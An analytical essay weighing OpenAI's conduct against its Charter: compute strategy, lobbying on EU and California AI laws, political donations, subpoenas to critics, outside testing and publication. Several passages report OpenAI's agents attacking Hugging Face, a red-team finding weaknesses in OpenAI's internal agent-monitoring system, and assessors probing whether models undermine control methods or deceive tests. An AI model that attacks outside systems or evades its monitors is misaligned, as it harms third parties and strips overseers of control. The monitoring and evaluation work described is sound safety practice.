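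The claim that outsiders have too little influence is weaker. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, runs no frontier laboratory, but he chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is written for policymakers. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that he has told policymakers that dangers once thought theoretical are now appearing in real models. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). OpenAI itself had a hearing in Congress in April 2018, when it had no commercial products.

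Bengio helped to invent the technology, and few campaigners have his standing. Even so, he can only ask companies to slow down. Altman can order a pause, as he did that same month, but only on OpenAI's own models.

Governments can overrule the builders too. In 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. If governments make the final decision, someone who can persuade them may matter as much as someone who can train a model.

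Even so, Bengio seems to agree with OpenAI that advocacy is not enough. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build trustworthy advanced AI. It has C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is a little over US$200 million, less than OpenAI would spend in an average day under its current infrastructure plan.

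### Whether OpenAI would use its influence better

OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how to use a technical lead before they published the Charter. In autumn 2017, Dario Amodei hired a policy adviser who suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the AI companies, and later help them and the US government work towards an international agreement. Greg Brockman saw this as a way to raise money, according to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima. His idea was that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments, specifically the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them.

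*The Atlantic* later described this as the "Countries Plan", under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. According to 龙玥's Chinese summary of the magazine's reporting, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever expected governments to take AGI away from private companies sooner or later, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it. This suggests that the two founders doubted whether the builders of AGI would keep control of it.

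Amodei wrote to them in December 2017 that the plan would worsen the arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The two sides still disagree about what the plan was. OpenAI dropped it, and the company published the Charter in April 2018.

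### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei did not object to building at the frontier. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence is mostly a matter of scale, and he later led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the Journal, he told people he had contributed more to the Charter than Brockman had.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark and nearly a dozen others, and they founded Anthropic. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) traces the split to a disagreement with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. The Journal's account also describes quarrels over power and credit. When Altman tried to persuade Amodei to stay, Amodei said that to do so he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

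Shortly before leaving OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting two kinds of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

Amodei read the Charter differently from OpenAI. He accepted that a laboratory had to be on the cutting edge, but he thought it should use that position mainly for safety research, with enough commerce to support it. OpenAI came to treat its products as the main way of benefiting people.

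By August 2026 Anthropic had a reported $70 billion in annualised revenue and was training ever stronger models under Amodei, who has put the chance of AI going extremely badly at 25%. No one has published a calculation of how its work divides between the public good and the market, but a split of 75% to 25% looks unlikely.

According to the Chinese translation of The Information's report, Amodei had long feared that Altman and OpenAI would control the most powerful AI. OpenAI's founders had feared the same of Google. Each group reasoned that it had to build frontier AI because it did not trust the people already building it, which led to three frontier laboratories where there might have been one.

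The laboratories cannot all be the most responsible, but one of them could be. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggests that they do differ in how responsible they are. But being the best of them may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

People inside a laboratory are also badly placed to judge whether it is the responsible one. In a letter urging safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had once played down the risks of his own field because he loved the work. OpenAI's staff may still be right about their company, but outsiders should give more weight to what each laboratory has given up for safety than to how sincerely its staff believe it is responsible.

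### Building early to avoid a sudden jump

In a 2023 essay, Altman gave another reason to build soon. He distinguished how soon AGI arrives from the speed of takeoff, the transition from AGI to far more powerful systems. He thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, partly because early AGI would leave "less of a compute overhang".

A compute overhang is computing power that exists but nobody has yet used to train AI. Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year. If laboratories use it as it arrives, each year's model gets three times as much as the last, and people can learn from one model before the next appears. If every laboratory stops training for three years, the next model could get 27 times as much as the last, and society would face several years of progress at once.

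Altman also expected coordination to be easier if AGI came early. There are few leading laboratories now, but there could be dozens later. Today's laboratories are mostly in one country and use so many chips that they are hard to hide. Safety researchers would also probably learn more from a month studying a nearly human-level system than from a month studying a weak one.

The argument for using up the overhang depends on chip supply continuing to grow during a pause. But chipmakers build factories in expectation of orders, and many of the largest orders come from AI companies. If the laboratories stopped for three years, chip production would grow more slowly and the jump afterwards would be smaller than 27 times. The laboratories would also have three more years for safety research, though with weaker models to study.

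Altman's conduct raised a further doubt, because a person worried about too much computing power being ready for AGI would not normally try to create much more of it. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that even 1% of this would nearly double the world's yearly spending on chipmaking equipment.

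Altman could fairly reply that the overhang consists only of unused computing power, so new chips add nothing to it if OpenAI trains on them straight away. But many of OpenAI's chips run ChatGPT for customers, and OpenAI could switch them to training a new model or running huge numbers of copies of one. This reserve of chips grows as OpenAI's business grows.

Some commenters under *Sam Altman*, a LessWrong post on the essay, suspected that Altman had found a reason for what he already wanted to do. One agreed that short timelines might help coordination, but only if OpenAI worked hard at it, and thought that releasing ChatGPT had made coordination worse. Another credited OpenAI with holding GPT-4 back partly to avoid speeding up the race. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the essay to a fine statement that ExxonMobil might make, promising to do everything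 environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

OpenAI's plans have moved away from the slow takeoff Altman hoped for. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki made an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals, and wrote that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. The 2023 essay had warned that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes "surprisingly quickly". Altman and Pachocki argue that people will need such systems to solve alignment in time. They also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, but OpenAI is working on the automated researcher before any such organisation exists.

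### What it costs to stay at the frontier

In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned", because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power. Its reading of the Charter changed with this decision. As a nonprofit with a hundred staff, OpenAI could hope to stay on the cutting edge through good ideas, but once it believed in scale, it also had to keep up with its rivals' spending.

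OpenAI's safety staff were affected almost at once. According to the translated report from The Information, Amodei's team worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by months.

OpenAI at one point spoke of $1.4 trillion in data-centre commitments over eight years. Futurism reported in 2026 that the company planned to spend $600 billion on infrastructure through 2030, less than half the original sum but over a shorter period. If the two figures cover the same things and the spending is spread evenly, the yearly rate fell by about a third, from $175 billion to $120 billion over the five years from 2026. Chang's later report on the draft listing documents described a "spending web" of $665 billion. On any of these figures, OpenAI's planned yearly spending is more than twice its annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

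*Sam Altman Stopped Overseeing AI Safety. He Is Building Datacenters Instead*, a post by the blogger KiK, reported that Altman had also handed oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Brockman, so that he could concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and data centres. Chen may know more about model safety than Altman does, so the oversight did not necessarily get worse. But the change shows that Altman thought fundraising and infrastructure were what leadership most needed from him.

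All this spending has kept OpenAI at the frontier without putting it clearly in front. Anthropic, which described its own approach to infrastructure as "disciplined", was level with OpenAI in the race towards AGI by September 2026, according to 龙玥's summary. Anthropic also appears to earn more, with revenue of $70 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion. OpenAI says Anthropic overstates its revenue by billions because it counts the full price customers pay, including the part that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google. The difference in accounting probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it. Google, the company OpenAI's founders wanted to counterbalance, is still at the frontier too.

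OpenAI has two close rivals, but it still meets the Charter's requirement to be *on* the cutting edge. It can't set the pace for everyone, because it can't slow down for long without losing its place.

### Video, devices and the limits of the core

After its argument about the cutting edge, OpenAI set a narrower goal. It expected AI to affect society before AGI arrived, so it said it would try to lead in areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise". "Directly" suggests that OpenAI meant to choose these areas carefully, though it did not promise to stay out of others.

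Coding agents fit the principle of technical leadership easily, because they draw on what OpenAI knows best and the company needs them to automate research. Consumer video is harder to justify. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora as an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos, much like TikTok. OpenAI's scientists believed that models trained on video learn to simulate the physical world, which could be useful for AGI, but the company could have done that research without building a social feed. Altman answered critics of the app by saying that almost all of OpenAI's research effort still went to AGI and that the company needed money for computing.

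The word "directly" seems to rule out counting a business as aligned with the mission only because it raises money for AGI, since any profitable business would then qualify.

OpenAI had never made hardware, so to move into devices it agreed in May 2025 to pay about $6.5 billion for io, a company co-founded by Jony Ive, who led the design of the iPhone. By November 2026 OpenAI and Apple were suing each other, each alleging theft of trade secrets, according to Moveable Feed's *When AI’s Biggest Rivals Start Suing Like States* (2026). The newsletter describes the dispute as a fight for control of the next interface between people and software.

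The mission argument for devices is stronger than the one for video. Apple controls the phones through which a large part of the world reaches ChatGPT, and it could charge OpenAI more or favour a rival's assistant. A company that wants to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI therefore has a reason not to depend on Apple. But that goal is so broad that it could justify entering almost any consumer market. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that frontier capability was "only part of the job" and that turning it into useful tools was the bigger task. That makes products central to the mission, whereas in 2018 OpenAI presented leadership in particular areas as something to pursue on the way to AGI.

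### Leading while ready to stand aside

OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. On paper, this is compatible with staying at the frontier. OpenAI can stay there until such a project is about to succeed, and its models and researchers would then make its help worth having.

In practice, it becomes harder for OpenAI to stop as it gets better at leading. It has recruited people who want to build AGI, and most of them threatened to leave when the board fired Altman in 2023. *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* (Drew, 2025) reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" that week about merging with OpenAI. But the directors considering the merger could not have brought along staff who didn't want it.

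The data-centre contracts are a newer obstacle. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would lose much of the revenue it needs to pay for them but would still owe the suppliers. It could rent the computing power to the project it was helping, which would be valuable assistance and cover some of the cost. But it would have to make sure the project used the extra chips for safety work, or OpenAI would be supplying the sudden jump in computing power that Altman warned about in 2023.

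## Cooperation with policy institutions, and the lobbying record

Under "Cooperative orientation" in the Charter, OpenAI promised to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions". Governments that want to understand the strongest AI models have to ask OpenAI or one of its few rivals for help. Since 2022 OpenAI has also lobbied legislators in Europe and the United States, and until 2026 it mostly asked them for less regulation than they were planning.

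### Which dealings count as cooperation

The plainest way for OpenAI to cooperate with a public body is to share evidence and let the body test OpenAI's models. OpenAI can also advise lawmakers, as Jack Clark did when he took the Charter to Congress in April 2018, or lobby for or against rules that would bind it.

The promise clearly covers evidence and tests, because researchers and regulators can learn little about an unreleased model without the developer's help. It also covers honest advice. It does not oblige OpenAI to ask for new rules, or to support every bill, since some bills are bad and a company that shows a committee why a clause won't work is helping the committee.

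Lobbying against a rule can still break the spirit of the Charter's promise to cooperate. A company that answers every question lawmakers ask, then lobbies for an exemption from whatever they decide, has cooperated only where it had little to lose. To tell this apart from honest disagreement, it helps to know whether OpenAI made the same case in private as in public, and whether it offered to help fix a bill or only tried to stop it.

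### Europe's AI Act and California's SB 1047

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license developers of the most capable models. The previous year, OpenAI had asked the European Union for lighter regulation. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, and some lawmakers wanted to include general-purpose models because customers can use them for almost anything. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The paper became public in June 2023, after *Time* obtained it through a freedom-of-information request.

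The argument was reasonable, because a hospital that uses a language model to decide which patients to treat first creates a danger that a novelist using the same model does not. But accepting it would have left most of the duties with customers, who cannot inspect the model. OpenAI said it had commented at the request of EU policymakers, which makes the paper advice as well as lobbying. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 put such models in a separate category, with fewer duties than it set for high-risk systems. A few weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

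OpenAI took a harder line in California in 2024, when it opposed state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. In August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision of the bill, and that Congress showed no sign of acting.

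Anthropic also had doubts about SB 1047, but it proposed amendments, got some of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. This approach is close to what the Charter's promise seems to ask for. Kwon's preference for federal rules was at least consistent with what Altman had told the Senate. But since no federal bill was likely to pass, OpenAI was in practice asking for no binding rule. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

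### Overriding state laws, and SB 53

OpenAI made that preference more explicit in a March 2025 submission to the White House. It proposed that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government and in return get relief from state AI bills, of which it counted 781. Axios (2025) observed that month that the leading companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. Kwon had wanted the federal government to write the rules instead of California, but under the new proposal the federal government could set state rules aside without writing any of its own. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that summer, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

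Wiener had meanwhile introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which relied on disclosure instead of liability. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not name the bill. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code, and it had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, so California would have counted it as compliant from the start.

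Lehane argued that national bodies can run tests a state "simply cannot do", because some tests need classified knowledge. He was right about that, but SB 53 required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and did not require the state to test anything. A company that let CAISI test its models for national security risks would not have published anything as a result. The EU code was closer to SB 53, since its signatories must also write safety frameworks and report incidents, though they report to Brussels rather than California.

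Lehane's concern about duplication was fair for a company that operates everywhere, and OpenAI (2025) raised it publicly the next day, warning of a "patchwork of state rules". *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the most convenient regulator. The CAISI half of the request does look like that, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement but not from a law.

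Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 without the exemption. The law does let a state agency accept federal rules on incident reporting if they are at least as strict, and OpenAI welcomed this as a step towards harmonisation. Kwon later said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on it. Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. Kwon is right that OpenAI did not ask Newsom for a veto, but the exemption would have let OpenAI satisfy the law with agreements it had already made, so the law would have changed little for the company.

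### OpenAI asks for stronger rules

By June 2026 OpenAI had changed its position. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. It still wanted federal law to override state law on frontier safety, but only once Congress had passed a comprehensive framework that included tests by CAISI. This offer is much better than the one of March 2025, because the states would lose their powers in exchange for a binding law. A month earlier, Axios (2026) had summarised Lehane's view as being that AI companies needed "light regs, contracts" from the government.

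After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, its AI law. The law covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They generally have 15 days to report an incident in which a model causes damage, or 24 hours if someone could die. The attack did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the state to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI asked Governor Newsom for shutdown controls and independent audits. SB 1047, which OpenAI had fought two years earlier, would have required both.

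Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that young firms often cannot absorb compliance costs that large ones can. The revenue threshold weakens this objection because it already exempts most start-ups. A better objection is that OpenAI was already paying for the monitoring it wanted the law to require, so the change would mostly burden rivals of its own size that were not. Even so, a legal duty would have stopped OpenAI from quietly dropping the monitoring later.

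In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

| Bill | What it would do | Whom it mainly regulates |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Let the state designate independent organisations to assess AI risks | Assessors |
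| AB 1405 | Set registration and independence rules for AI audits | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Require screening of orders for synthetic genes | Gene-synthesis companies |

Only the children's bill would directly bind OpenAI, and the company had already written to Newsom supporting it. The legislature had passed all four bills before Lehane endorsed them, so OpenAI could influence only whether the governor signed them. Lehane wrote in the same post that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. The company did support it once it was law, but hardly did so while it was a bill.

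On 15 September he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require independent audits of the largest companies' models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal audit mandate. This was harder to dismiss than his previous move because the bill would bind OpenAI and was still before Congress, so lobbying could affect the outcome.

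Newsom ordered state agencies that week to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November his expert panel recommended mandatory audits and allowing state officials to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). By 2 December he was planning an executive order to let agencies start preparing for such rules before the legislature passed them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

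OpenAI's stated reason for the change is plausible. Its own agents had just shown how dangerous a model can be before release, and a company that learns this ought to change its mind. But the attack had also made some kind of regulation likely, and a company facing new rules gains by helping to write them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour for now, but they would predict different behaviour if public attention faded while a strong bill could still pass.

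OpenAI's legal structure does not settle which way the company would go. Directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, but Not For Private Gain noted that this rule does not expressly cover lobbying, so they may weigh what a safety bill would cost shareholders. However, the attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, so the committee could perhaps bring lobbying on safety laws under the rule by reviewing that lobbying.

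### Political money

In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a super PAC. Such a committee can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments, and it campaigns for a single national AI policy instead of state laws. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 and promised the same amount for 2026. The 2025 gift was large for a political donation, but it was less than a thousandth of the value of his OpenAI shares.

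The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In June 2026, OpenAI listed the act among the laws it supports. Legislators trying to judge OpenAI's view of the act will see both the company's stated support and the group's opposition to its sponsor.

Brockman says he donates as a private individual and sees the donations as serving OpenAI's mission. According to press reports in February 2026, OpenAI told its staff that the company itself would not give to super PACs. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million of company money that month to a group that supports AI regulation. OpenAI promises "transparency and accountability in political engagement" on its policy page, *Our approach to public policy*.

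Brockman's private spending is legally separate from OpenAI, and the Charter does not bind it. That separation matters less for the promise to cooperate, because lawmakers have good reason to connect a company with the president who helps run it. Evidence and advice can help legislators write a better bill, but spending money to unseat one of them mainly teaches the others to avoid the subject.

### Subpoenas to critics

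In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Musk. One went to Encode, an AI policy group that had campaigned for SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home to deliver a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist and congressional office the group had talked to about the restructuring.

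Kwon explained that Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case opposing the restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding and coordinating its critics. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about funding, since it was arguing in court that Musk was running a campaign against it, and a group that files a brief can expect some attention from the other side. But one question about funding would have been enough. Calvin's conversations with legislators about a safety bill had little to do with whether Musk was paying for opposition to the restructuring.

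Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become a frightening power. Encode and the Midas Project are research and policy institutions in the ordinary sense, so the Charter's promise of cooperation arguably covers them. OpenAI is free to disagree with them, but a small charity that has to hire lawyers and search its messages has less time for policy work, whatever OpenAI intended.

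The Midas Project was still active in September 2026, when it alleged that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 with its Astra releases by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Government testers and outside assessors

OpenAI's record is best on accepting outside tests. It was among the first companies to make voluntary agreements with CAISI and with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. In September 2025 it reported that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT's agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits the British institute's work on biological misuse with concrete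 improvements. OpenAI gave both bodies access they could not have got elsewhere, and it published some of the results even though they were unflattering.

Independent testers worked under tighter terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation. Such review can protect company secrets, but readers cannot know what the team would have refused to approve.

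Testing a finished model also misses many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. The Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased models, fits both points.

For three weeks from 21 July, OpenAI let a METR employee and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research examine the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. They had access to internal code and interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several previously unknown weaknesses.

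On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.

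Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is awkward for a safety check, because an employee with a safety concern may not want the company to know. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

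Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. In one clear improvement on METR's terms in June, OpenAI agreed that public explanations of the limits on Apollo Research's work could follow Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI withholds something important, readers should at least learn that the assessors could not see it.

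### California's inquiry

Assessors negotiate the terms of their access to OpenAI, but a state investigator can demand documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI after the summer's attacks, and when he sued the company on 16 November he accused it of obstructing the inquiry. According to the complaint, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents it knew about.

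OpenAI had not replied to CyberScoop's request for comment when the report was published. The accusation is one side's account in a lawsuit, and companies often dispute how much a subpoena covers and hand over documents in stages. OpenAI has voluntarily disclosed several other incidents since the Hugging Face attack, but it chose which ones to disclose, and Bonta asked for all of them. If his description is accurate, OpenAI gave the state's attorney general less access to its records than it had given two visiting researchers that summer.

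## The expected decline in open publication

In the Charter's last paragraph, on what it shares with the public, OpenAI forecast that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI shows some of its work only to governments and invited testers.

OpenAI was forecasting its own conduct, so it could make the forecast come true at any time, and it broke no promise by publishing less. But it attributed the expected decline to safety and security concerns, and anyone can check that reason against what it did. Withholding dangerous methods protects the public, but OpenAI did not say in the Charter that it would also withhold methods to keep rivals from copying them, which protects its business.

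The second half of the forecast reads like compensation for the first. OpenAI wrote that sharing safety research would become more important, but did not say it would share more of it. Still, the sentence comes right after a commitment to public goods, and OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it was keeping that commitment if it published less of everything.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The forecast seemed to come true within a year. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. It published a paper but released only a small version of the model, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It feared that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion, to mass-produce spam, abuse and fake news. The announcement quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing and said GPT-2 might be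 an early case of the concerns described there. OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In his 2026 principles, Altman called the concern about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but said it led to OpenAI's strategy of iterative deployment. He is right that the full model did no great harm, but a precaution against an unknown danger can be sensible even if the danger never appears, and this one delayed the full release by nine months. Of OpenAI's early releases, GPT-2 is the one where the company's reason for holding back most closely matched the Charter's.

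In May 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its design and the mix of its training data. OpenAI did not release the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model. Instead, it let chosen developers use GPT-3 over the internet and soon began charging them.

OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing GPT-3's weights in 2020. Selling access would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. Only the last reason concerns safety. That September, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model, while other customers could only send requests to it.

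The GPT-3 paper was still useful to other laboratories. In 2022 Meta trained a model of the same size and shared it with researchers. OpenAI made such imitation much harder in March 2023, when it published a 98-page report on GPT-4 without giving the model's size, design, hardware or training method. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be*, complained that OpenAI was "disclosing *nothing*" about the training data. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for withholding the details.

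| Release | Weights | Size and design | Training data | OpenAI's main reasons for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Released in full after nine months | Published | Described, not released | Misuse |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Withheld | Published | Described, not released | Revenue, the cost of running it, misuse |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Competition and safety |

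The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, declared the original charter dead and called GPT-4 "the final nail in that coffin". This is unfair as a criticism of OpenAI's secrecy, because OpenAI had said in the Charter that it expected to publish less. The criticism is much stronger if it is about competition, which was the first of the two reasons OpenAI gave for withholding details about GPT-4 and was not among the Charter's reasons for publishing less.

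### Sutskever's account of the reasons

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the change in an interview with The Verge that Fortune (2023) quoted. "We were wrong," he said of the company's earlier openness. He argued that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it made no sense to give it away. The Charter gives the same reason, but it applies to a future system. When The Verge asked why OpenAI had kept GPT-4's details secret, Sutskever put competition first, saying that many companies wanted to build the same thing.

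Sutskever was even clearer in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, published in April 2023. Asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed Microsoft's money, he replied that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver. "Right now, it is indeed in the competitive phase," he said, but a day would come when safety was the obvious reason. He also gave the best argument for openness, which is that it keeps power from concentrating in the few companies that build AI. OpenAI had pledged in the Charter to avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power, so closing its research had a drawback by its own standards.

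"We were wrong" also simplifies the history. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting staff for the time being. Musk replied "Yup". So the founders had planned from the start to become less open eventually. OpenAI also removed a line about openly sharing its plans from its tax filings.

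OpenAI could argue that competition and safety are the same reason for withholding its methods. In the Charter it worried about a race to AGI, and a laboratory that publishes its methods helps more competitors join the race. This argument is reasonable, and a careful laboratory might well keep its methods private because of it, but it would also justify hiding anything a rival might find useful for as long as there are rivals. Sutskever, who knew why OpenAI had made the decision, did not use this argument. He treated competition and safety as separate reasons and said that the decision was based on competition.

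### The open-weight models of 2025

Competition also pushed OpenAI toward openness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. On January 31, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman replied, as quoted by Vice, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

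On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the release twice that summer, the second time for more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back after publishing them. Its staff had trained a version of the larger model to be as good as possible at hacking and dangerous biology, as a malicious user might. They concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and published the method and results.

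This was a better way to decide than OpenAI had in 2019, when it had to guess what people might do with GPT-2. It also gave other developers a test they could copy. But OpenAI was still guarded about how it had made the models. In the model card, it described the design down to the number of attention heads (the components that let a model relate one word to another), but said little about the training data except that it was text and ran to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

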